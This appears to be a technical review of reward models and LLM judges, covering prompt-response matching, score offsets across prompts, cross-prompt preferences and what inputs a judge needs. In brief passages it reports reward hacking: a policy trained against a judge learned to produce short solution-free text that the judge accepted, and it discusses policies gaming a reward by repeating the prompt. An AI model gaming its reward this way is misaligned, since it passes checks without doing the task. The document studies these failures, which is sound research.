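The calculation ignores punctuation, capital letters and articles. Suppose the question is "How long should I boil an egg?" From the response "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one," a model might infer "How long should you boil an egg?", which shares five of six words with the original and scores 0.83. From "About ten minutes," it might infer "How long does it take?", which scores 0.36. A response about tides would probably score zero.

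Bayes' rule connects this to instruction-following difficulty:

log p(x | y) = log( p(y | x) / p(y) ) + log p(x)

For a given prompt x, log p(x) is constant across responses, so ranking responses by how well they predict the prompt is the same as ranking them by how much the prompt helps predict them. FLIP replaces the exact probability with one guess at the prompt and a word count. This is crude, but it works with any language model that can generate text and needs no preference data.

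Wang and colleagues intended FLIP for small models, which are often poor judges but can still write a plausible instruction. They tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where the task is to choose the best of four responses and random guessing would score 25 percent. FLIP averaged 34.5 percent. As judges, the same models averaged 17.3 percent when rating responses separately, 19.7 percent when comparing pairs and 21.0 percent when ranking all four.

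The judges fell below chance because ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that an unreadable verdict is useless in practice, but they also report accuracy on valid outputs only. The table gives both accuracy figures, with the best of the three judging methods in each column. The last column shows results for Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human and AI preferences and scored under slightly different rules.

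| Part of RewardBench 2 | FLIP | Best judge | FLIP, valid only | Best judge, valid only | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 59.6 | 27.3 | 61.3 | 40.8 | 79.5 |
| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 29.7 | 58.0 |
| Precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |

On valid outputs, FLIP leads by about 20 points on staying on topic and by almost nothing elsewhere, as expected of a measure of relevance. An error sometimes changes the inferred instruction, as when a list of 1990s films includes some from the 2000s and the model infers a wider range of years. But the model can usually infer the same mathematics problem from a wrong solution as from a right one. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP still led on relevance, with 70.3 percent against 47.3 for the best judging method, but trailed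 on mathematics, with 26.3 against 36.1.

FLIP was more useful for choosing among a model's own answers and for training than these figures suggest. Using it to choose from 16 responses raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 54.0 to 62.5 percent. Choosing by direct word overlap between prompt and response, with no inference step, lowered accuracy to 52.3 percent. In GRPO training, a language model's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model used FLIP, and to 63.5 when that reward model was used as a judge instead.

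A policy could game the reward by repeating the prompt in its answer. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that full repetition fell from 5.3 to 2.3 percent of responses after training, while paraphrasing hardly changed. The policy apparently didn't learn to do this in that run, though it might in a longer one.

Short answers are a more basic problem. "Paris" correctly answers "What is the capital of France?", but it could just as well answer a question about where the Eiffel Tower is. Wang and colleagues excluded the part of RewardBench 2 with one-word answers and suggest checking such answers by exact match, which requires knowing the right answer. FLIP still beat the judges on short and medium-length responses, but its largest gains were on long ones. Wang and colleagues also excluded the safety part, for the same reason that refusals are a problem for CARP. They suggest reversing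 the reward for unsafe requests, but a developer would then need another way to decide which requests are unsafe.

### Should the response-only signal go?

For some faults, a purer match signal clearly would not make a better reward, although everything above assumes it would. Suppose one answer contains a garbled sentence and another doesn't, and a reward model scores the clean one 2 points higher under every prompt. Mao and colleagues' condition assigns all 2 points to the prompt-free gap and none to the prompt-related one. A score that kept only the prompt-related part would treat the answers as equal. Their training rule would classify the same gap as a prejudice and postpone the pair, even though the preference is right.

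A response-only signal can also be a sensible guess when the prompt is vague. In the ten-prompt example, eight of ten people wanted detail. If the next person writes only "Tell me about the tides", they would probably prefer the longer answer, but a scorer without any response-only signal would have to choose at random. The guess becomes harmful when training against it leads a language model to write long answers for people who asked for short ones.

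FLIP's results give some idea of how much a pure relevance measure misses. On factuality, it scores 30 points below a small trained reward model that can use both kinds of signal, although some of that gap is due to the training data. There is a stronger case for using the match as an addition or a guide, as CARP and Mao et al. do, and for removing particular response-only features, such as bold text, when there is independent evidence that they don't affect quality.

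None of the four methods can supply that evidence. A large prompt-free gap could reflect a difference in accuracy or a preference for bullet points. Most preference datasets contain only one human judgement of each pair of responses, under one prompt. Asking annotators to compare the same two responses under several prompts would show whether people share the model's prompt-free preference.

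## What changes when scores are compared across prompts?

The prompt offset c(x) cancels when a reward model compares responses to the same prompt, but remains when a developer scores a large pool of prompts and responses and keeps the top 30 percent for training, or accepts every response above a fixed score. Either method can therefore select poor responses even if the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly.

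Here is a made-up pool of five prompts with two responses each. People rated every response from 0 to 4. One column shows the scores after lowering prompt A's by 1 and raising prompt D's by 2, and another shows the scores after subtracting each prompt's mean score.

| Prompt | Human ratings | Original scores | Scores with offsets | Scores minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 2.0 and 1.4 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.3 and −0.3 |
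| B | 4 and 2 | 1.8 and 0.4 | 1.8 and 0.4 | 0.7 and −0.7 |
| C | 3 and 1 | 1.1 and −0.5 | 1.1 and −0.5 | 0.8 and −0.8 |
| D | 2 and 1 | 0.3 and −0.5 | 2.3 and 1.5 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
| E | 1 and 0 | −0.6 and −1.2 | −0.6 and −1.2 | 0.3 and −0.3 |
| Prompts of the top three | | A, A, B | B, D, D | B, C, D |
| Mean rating of the top three | | 3.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

Best-of-2 picks the same five responses in every column, with a mean rating of 2.8, but the top three of the ten responses differ from column to column. With the offsets, two of the top three are the mediocre responses to prompt D. Subtracting each prompt's mean score would remove any offset, but it would also remove the information that both responses to A are better than both responses to D.

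### Measuring selection from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their protocol, Poolwise, to measure this kind of selection. It keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of a pool and reports the mean human rating of the kept responses, with within-prompt accuracy reported separately. The main test set has 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, so the protocol keeps 454 of 1,512 responses. Random selection would give a mean helpfulness of 2.83 on the 0 to 4 scale, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. The sets selected by their six main reward models had means of 3.20 to 3.33.

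Within-prompt accuracy isn't a perfect guide to which model will select best from responses pooled across prompts. When one of nine scorers was chosen by its pooled selection on half the prompts, the set it selected from the other half was rated 0.04 points higher than when the scorer was chosen by within-prompt accuracy. The difference vanished without the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Those prompts contain no pair with a winner, so they can't affect within-prompt accuracy, but they can add four good or four bad responses to the pool.

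### Training with and without prompt means

In the regression loss on ratings, only the error in each prompt's mean constrains the offset, and removing that term slightly improved within-prompt accuracy on HelpSteer. To find out what the term contributes to selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the same Qwen3 models, trained on 5,239 prompts with or without the correct means, and compared them with models that learned means shuffled between prompts. The conditions were otherwise identical, with five random seeds each. These are the results on 1,123 held-out prompts.

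| Training | Kept responses, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Kept responses, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| No mean term | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At the larger size, models with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by models without a mean term, with a 95 percent interval of 0.072 to 0.160. The difference was positive for every seed at both sizes. On these prompts, random selection would give an average rating of 2.850, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.808. With correct means, the larger models got 52 percent of the way from random to the best possible selection, compared with 39 percent without a mean term. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy would pick the one without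 a mean term.

Shuffled means did about as well as no means for the larger model and slightly worse for the smaller one. This rules out the idea that any mean target would help, for example by keeping the scores on a stable scale.

Correct means also helped when the models were trained on HelpSteer2 pairs. Prompts account for almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, but a pair's mean rating also reflects the quality of its two responses. A pair rated 4 and 3 has the same gap as a pair rated 1 and 0, and the model can learn that the first pair is better only from the mean term. When selecting from the HelpSteer pool, the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on these pairs reached 3.222 with correct means, 3.162 without a mean term and 3.042 with the Bradley-Terry loss.

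Better ranking within prompts may explain part of that advantage, since the correct means also raised pair accuracy in this experiment. It probably isn't the main part, because correct means improved pooled selection by 0.078 points over shuffled means but improved best-of-four selection by only 0.021, with an interval that included zero.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

Removing the offset, an obvious remedy if it is arbitrary, lowered the quality of the selected set for all six reward models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment. They had two small language models write six reference responses each to every prompt, then subtracted the mean score of these twelve from the score of each response in the pool. This subtraction can't change the order of the responses to a prompt.

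| Reward model | Share of kept responses replaced | Mean rating, added | Mean rating, removed | Change in selected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| URM | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

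The change equals the share replaced times the difference between the two ratings. For the Qwen3-based Skywork model, the change is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. The added responses were about as good as a random draw from the pool.

The loss occurs because centering changes which prompts supply the responses. After centering, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 responses came from the third of prompts whose responses were rated best, and 28 to 91 more came from the third whose responses were rated worst. A centered score measures how much better a response is than the responses two small models wrote for the same prompt. On an easy prompt, a good response is only slightly better than theirs, so it gets a low centered score.

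Most of the possible improvement also comes from changing how places are divided among prompts. If each reward model kept its ranking within each prompt but divided the 454 places among prompts in the best possible way, the helpfulness of the selected responses would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts would then add at most 0.055 points. These figures probably overstate what a better scorer could gain, because the best division is based on the observed ratings, including their errors, and each response has only one rating.

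Centering also hurt selection in other tests. It lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses at every retention rate from 10 to 70 percent, and it cut the share that followed precise instructions, measured on IFEval, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, coverage of key content fell for five of the six models, though not always clearly, and barely changed for ArmoRM. Two Claude models used as judges also selected worse responses after centering, by 0.098 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.215 for Haiku 5.5.

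Milder corrections didn't beat the raw scores. The researchers used half the prompts to choose how much of the reference mean to subtract, and the best amount was almost always zero. A predictor that used only prompt-level information selected sets rated 3.02 to 3.15. This is worse than the raw scores but well above the 2.83 for random selection, even though such a predictor gives all four responses to a prompt the same score.

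So the offsets in these models contain useful information, at least within one dataset, but they are less dependable between datasets. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30 percent of one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half but 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2. A developer who wants to keep a fixed share of a new dataset would have to reset the threshold.

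### Does better selection produce a better model?

The practical reason to select better responses is to train a better language model on them. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool once by raw scores and once by centered scores. The two resulting sets shared only 30 percent of their combined examples. The researchers then used each set to preference-train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

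The training made no detectable difference. Models trained on either set won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained starting model, and neither of two LLM judges clearly preferred one trained model over the other.

This null result is weak evidence that selection doesn't matter. If training on either set barely changed the model, any difference between the sets would have been hard to detect. The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the experiment, when the order of the responses was reversed, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts, and the other on 8 to 12 percent. The experiment doesn't establish that the two selections are equally good, nor that a 0.1-point improvement in selected helpfulness has a benefit.

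### How much of a score belongs to the prompt?

The share of variance between prompts summarizes how strongly scores cluster by prompt:

share = (variance between prompts) / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

A share of 0 means two responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than two responses to different prompts. A share of 1 means all responses to a prompt get the same score. Estimates from small groups can fall slightly below 0.

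| Source of scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six main reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Model scores cluster by prompt more than human ratings do on both datasets, but the comparison is less clear on HelpSteer. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and random rating errors add to the variance within prompts. Correcting for these errors raises the share of variance in human ratings that lies between prompts to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters were, and the top of that range overlaps with the models' shares.

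Rater noise can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, because the corrected human share is still about zero. The rating procedure might explain it. Wang and colleagues' annotators rated both responses to a prompt together and may have used the scale to separate them, which would reduce any differences between prompts. It can't have removed all of those differences, because ratings of response complexity had a share of about 0.64 on the same dataset.

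A high share can occur without a large offset, because responses to one prompt resemble each other and even a response-only scorer would give them similar scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer2 prompt with one fixed instruction, the six reward models' shares were still 0.44 to 0.59. Much of the clustering therefore occurs even when the models can't see the original prompts.

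Reward models do seem to need the prompt to predict which prompts received good responses. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a model's mean score for a prompt and the mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts. When a fixed instruction replaced them, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores still clustered by prompt, but the clusters had little relation to the human ratings.

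The share also can't be used to identify the best model for selection, because squashing all the scores through an increasing function changes the share but not the selected set.

### When overall agreement hides poor choices

A scorer can also have the opposite weakness, doing well across prompts but badly within them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate responses each. The judge's scores, from 0 to 100, had an overall correlation of 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data, which a developer might consider good enough. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's mean from both sets of scores.

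The two figures differ because prompts account for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

With r_within at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, so a judge that agreed equally well on prompt averages but ranked each prompt's responses at random would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

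To measure the practical cost, Landesberg calculated recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the mean reference score of the responses chosen. Recovery was 21.0 percent of the possible benefit of best-of-four, and the judge picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time.

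Ties caused much of the trouble. The judge used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score in about 67 percent of comparisons. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Where the separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not, the direct comparison nearly always produced a winner and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

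The 61.2 percent figure is for choosing between two responses, and 500 of the pairs were easy because one response was deliberately unhelpful. Landesberg found that the gains from pairwise judging didn't always carry over to stricter tests with four candidates. Pairwise judging also makes pooled selection harder, because comparisons within a prompt remove information about that prompt's level.

### Learning a common scale from user reactions

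In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to train a reward model whose scores are comparable across prompts from the start. Their data come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A user's next message is evidence of how good the previous response was if it corrects an error or expresses thanks. A language model classified these reactions, and the researchers discarded neutral ones, leaving about 186,000 responses labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

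The reward model outputs three probabilities, P₁, P₂ and P₃, where P_k is the probability that the label h is greater than k. The loss and the final score are

L = −Σ_k [ 1(h > k) · log P_k + 1(h ≤ k) · log(1 − P_k) ]

R = 1 + P₁ + P₂ + P₃

where 1(·) equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6, and the loss for a response labelled 3 is 0.72. Unlike ordinary regression, this method doesn't assume that the steps between labels are equal. Like ordinary regression, it fixes the offset.

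To test comparability, Peng and colleagues measured how often responses with positive reactions outscored those with negative reactions, regardless of their prompts, among 948 held-out WildChat responses. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. However, the test labels came from the same source and nearly the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it a considerable advantage.

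That advantage disappeared on human ratings from a different source. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran WildReward on the HelpSteer pool, it selected responses with a mean rating of 3.24, near the bottom of the 3.20 to 3.33 range for their six main models. Centering lowered the mean rating by 0.165 points.

A reward model may also learn the wrong offset from user reactions, because people complain more about responses to some kinds of request than others, even when the responses are right. Peng and colleagues found 572 complaints about justified refusals and corrected their labels. Without these corrections, accuracy on test pairs where the right response was a refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. Other kinds of unfair complaint could lower the scores for whole groups of prompts without anyone noticing.

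Using WildReward to choose the best and worst of eight responses for preference training raised a Llama model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for ArmoRM. But this procedure compares responses to the same prompt, so comparability across prompts did not directly contribute to the result.

### Asking people to compare answers to different prompts

Annotators can also directly compare responses to different prompts. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed people and ChatGPT two prompts, each with its own response, and asked which response was better, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. An accurate summary of one article could beat a poor summary of another. The researchers collected these joint preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and for responses to general requests to an assistant.

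In one example, someone asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the response suggests that the dog may have dry skin and need a bath. Someone else asks for a chili recipe, and the responder claims to have no cooking experience. Each response had lost to another response to the same prompt. An annotator who compared the two preferred the one about the dog because it at least answered the question.

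When annotators compared responses to different prompts, they chose a winner in 71 percent of the cases where both responses had won, or both had lost, their original comparisons. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators chose the earlier loser or called a tie 48 percent of the time. This would be expected if prompts differ in how good their responses are, since the loser of a strong pair may be better than the winner of a weak one. Noise must also explain some of it. Two people agreed on 62 percent of these comparisons for summaries and 69 percent for general requests, compared with 69 and 70 percent when both responses answered the same prompt.

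To train on such data, Bansal and colleagues extended DPO to the joint probability of a prompt and its response. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), has the implicit reward

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

The first term is DPO's reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it acts as a prompt offset, which DPO alone cannot include. If the two prompts are identical, the second term cancels and JPO reduces to DPO. A possible drawback is that the model can lower its loss by making some prompts more probable without improving its answers.

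The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference responses, with ChatGPT as judge. The KTO method learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

| Method | Summaries | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO trained on about twice as many comparisons as DPO because it used both the ordinary and the joint ones. With the same number of comparisons as DPO, it still reached 71.9 percent on summaries. However, ChatGPT both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's preferences.

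JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that experiment used artificial joint preferences. The researchers paired winners from some prompts with losers from others and assumed that the winner was better. Their own findings imply that annotators would have disagreed or called a tie in almost half of such cases.

### What cross-prompt comparisons determine

Preferences within prompts can't distinguish the original scores in the table at the start of this section from the scores with offsets, but enough comparisons between prompts can. Under the original scores, people would prefer the weaker response to A over the stronger response to D with probability σ(1.4 − 0.3), or 0.75. With the offsets, the probability is σ(0.4 − 2.3), or 0.13. If comparisons between at least four pairs of prompts connect all five prompts, the five free offsets reduce to a single constant added to every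 score, which has no effect on selection.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the score differences from a neural network Bradley-Terry model approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The proof does not require the two responses to share a prompt.

Sun and colleagues also argue that cross-prompt labels should be more accurate. Suppose an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β is the annotator's skill. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because average quality also varies between prompts, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. In their example with normally distributed quality, annotators label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly when β times the standard deviation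 within a prompt equals 1. If prompt averages vary as much as the responses to one prompt do, accuracy on cross-prompt pairs would be 72.5 percent.

The argument assumes that a given difference in quality is as easy to see across prompts as within one. Bansal and colleagues found that people agreed less often when the prompts differed, which casts doubt on this assumption. Some comparisons may not have a clear answer. The researchers mention a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, where a good response to the first is helpful and a good response to the second is a refusal. They suggest comparing across prompts only when the prompts are reasonably similar.

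Sun and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using reward models as simulated annotators. With 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on cross-prompt labels chose better responses in best-of-n tests than those trained on same-prompt labels. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality and mostly disappeared when their quality was very different. Pairs drawn at random were nearly as close in quality as pairs chosen to be similar, so cross-prompt comparisons might also help with ordinary preference data.

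The improvement appeared in best-of-n even though the offset doesn't affect which response is chosen there. Larger differences and cleaner labels apparently taught the models more about quality in general. Neither team tested selection from a pool of prompts, where learning the right offset should matter most.

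## What should an LLM judge be shown besides the response?

The builder of an LLM judge chooses what it scores by writing a template, which is a set of instructions with slots for texts. If the only slot is for the response, the judge is a response-only scorer, however capable the underlying model is. Adding a slot for the prompt makes it a pair scorer. The builder can also add slots for source documents, a reference answer, grading rules or earlier turns of the conversation without retraining the model.

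Which of these the judge needs depends on what it has to decide. Here are some made-up examples.

| What the judge has to decide | Where the deciding information is |
|---|---|
| Does the reply have three sentences, as requested? | The prompt |
| Does the summary agree with the article? | The article |
| Is 315 the right total? | A reference answer, or the problem and a correct calculation |
| The user wrote "Make it shorter." Is the new version shorter? | The earlier turns |
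| Does an essay with a missing citation deserve two marks or seven? | The grading rules |
| Does the reply contradict itself? | The response |

### When the deciding information is missing

Suppose a chatbot tells customers that a shop closes at six. The reply is right if the shop's current notice says six and wrong if it says eight. A judge that doesn't see the notice receives the same text in both cases, so it flags the same share f of right and wrong replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong replies it flags and the share of right replies it leaves alone:

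balanced accuracy = ½ · [ f + (1 − f) ] = 0.5

Making the judge stricter or more lenient would change f but not balanced accuracy. Better reasoning doesn't raise balanced accuracy either. The judge can beat 0.5 only if it already knows the shop's hours, or if right and wrong replies tend to differ in wording.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state a condition for what a judge needs. Let w be the material a response has to respect, h(w) the version of it that reaches the judge, and a(y, w) whether response y is acceptable. Then h is adequate if

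h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every response y

In the example, h can leave out the shop's address but not its closing time. So a judge needs only the parts of the material that could change a verdict.

Kumar and colleagues at a company called Hosho tested the idea on seven public benchmarks. In the main comparisons, the same model judged the same outputs with and without the material, using otherwise identical instructions. The researchers wrote down 83 predictions in advance, counting each part separately, and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their thresholds, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory. The predictions are in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written.

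### Source documents

Showing judges the source document made them much more accurate on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a document. On 1,100 of these claims, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Their list prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but even the most expensive judge did much worse without the document than the cheapest did with it. Without it, all three scored slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so their own knowledge or the wording of the claims helped a little.

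A judge without the source can still catch most errors, but it can also flag many correct sentences. On news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93 percent of the incorrect sentences and 80 percent of the correct ones without the article, compared with 84 percent and 31 percent with it. The article made the judge better by reducing false positives, but a developer who measured only the share of errors found would have concluded that it made the judge worse.

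The gains were much smaller on some tasks. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, where the judge apparently couldn't make good use of the source. When the judge saw the English text behind a translation, the share of errors it found fell by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. Across 49 types of error, the source tended to help most when the evidence for an error lay outside the response. But that correlation met the researchers' threshold only if they included the two translation sets, where the source did harm.

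Giving the judge the wrong document was worse than giving it none. On question-answering and similar tasks, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without a document, 20.9 with a document from another example, and 7.5 with the true source. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the true source did less damage, lowering the share of errors the judge found from 92 to 87 percent.

The judge also found nearly as many errors when shown only a small part of the source. For each claim in an answer, Kumar and colleagues selected the three most relevant source sentences, which together made up 11 percent of the source. The judge found 90.8 percent of the errors with these sentences alone and 92.7 percent with the full source, though its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer when it saw only the selected sentences. This is roughly what the adequacy condition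 predicts, but a real system would need a reliable way to find the relevant sentences. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint lowered false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88, but also lowered the share of errors found by half a point.

### Does the judge need the question?

To separate the effects of different inputs, Kumar and colleagues evaluated 166 answers that an assistant had written from retrieved passages. They included or left out the question, the source and an explicit list of requirements, and used either an LLM judge or a checker built from a much smaller language model. They then computed Shapley values for these four factors. A factor's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the four could be added.

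The share of errors the LLM judge found rose by 32 percentage points, entirely because it was shown the source. Showing it the list of requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing it the question improved neither measure.

The finding about the source is less secure than it looks from these figures. The researchers had predicted that the source would matter most of the four factors, but the choice of checker mattered more, because the small model labelled every claim unsupported when it had no source. They analysed the LLM judge separately only after that prediction failed. The result also depends on how they matched the judge's complaints to the errors that people had marked. On a larger sample, the share of errors found with the source rose by 26 points under a lenient matching rule and fell by 3 points under a strict one. The strict rule gave credit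 for quoting the faulty text even if the complaint was about something else, which favoured judges that complained about nearly everything.

The question probably added little here because the task was to check an answer against the passages. The judge can decide whether a passage gives a price range for building a second floor without seeing the question. It would need the question to decide whether the answer addressed what the user wanted, but the people who marked the errors weren't checking that.

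Showing the judge the prompt helps a great deal when the prompt contains the requirements. On IFEval, where prompts make checkable demands such as a word limit, the judge found 78 percent of violations when it saw the instruction and 38 percent when it didn't, even though it had a list of the kinds of demand that might apply. So the four-input result is a poor reason to withhold the prompt from a judge of general helpfulness.

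Showing the judge the question can even make it less accurate if it lacks supporting facts. On short factual questions from the HaluEval benchmark, Kumar and colleagues found that removing the question raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54 percent of correct answers when it saw the question but no supporting facts, and 20 percent when it didn't see the question. They suggest that the question prompts the judge to form its own answer, which it then treats as the truth. The two templates also differed in wording, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

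### When there is a reference answer

If a developer already has the correct answer, the judge only has to decide whether the response matches it. The judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and replies yes or no. Developers use this kind of judging to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one training run in which the language model learned to produce a few words with no solution in them, because the judge kept accepting them.

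They then tested judges on ten responses that contained no answer, so accepting any of them was an error. The table shows how often two Qwen2.5 judges accepted these responses, averaged over the ten, with and without the question in the template.

| Test set | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
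| MATH, high-school maths | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME, competition maths | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning, open-ended questions | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated false acceptances on maths, but on NaturalReasoning the larger judge still accepted half of the empty responses. Removing the question may help because a judge shown the question, the reference and the response sometimes checks whether the reference answers the question, which it does, instead of whether the response matches the reference. Without the question, the judge can only compare the response with the reference.

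Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for maths but warn that judging general reasoning often requires it. For instance, if the reference answer is "three hours" and the response is "at five o'clock", they agree only if the journey in the question began at two. A low rate of false acceptances doesn't show that a judge handles such cases well, since a judge that rejected every response would have a rate of zero.

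Training the judge can also reduce these errors, without leaving out the question. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 judging examples accepted the empty responses only 1.1 percent of the time with the question included. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 training examples of opening sentences without a solution, all labelled wrong, and the rate fell to 0.1 percent. The new judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary responses.

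The case for dropping the question also differs from the earlier finding that trained maths reward models ranked solutions nearly as well without it. Those models had no reference answer and relied on the written solution, whereas here the reference answer gives the judge what it would otherwise have to work out from the question.

A reference is much less useful when many different responses are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues tested this with news summaries, using one human-written reference summary per article, and with HaluEval's factual questions, which have a single correct answer. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy. For the factual questions, the judge always saw the question.

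| Additional material | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For summaries, showing the judge only the reference summary was no better than showing it neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge flagged 70 percent of correct sentences when it had both texts, compared with 31 percent when it had only the article. It seems to have treated true facts that the reference left out as unsupported, apparently relying on the reference even though it could have checked the article.

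On factual questions, the reference alone gave the best result. Some of this advantage is almost automatic, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference, making it easy to accept. The judge improved less at catching wrong answers, from 85.0 percent with the source to 88.2 percent with the reference. Each half of the comparison comes from a single dataset and judge, although three runs with the reference gave similar results.

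### Grading rules

Even with a model answer, a grader needs to know how many marks to deduct for each mistake. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three LLM judges graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The judges received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

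The judges' agreement was 0.77 with all the inputs, but fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Repeating the full version with different random seeds gave 0.76 to 0.82, so the drops are larger than the variation between runs. Their size is uncertain, though, because there were only 15 answers and the 95 percent interval around the original 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91.

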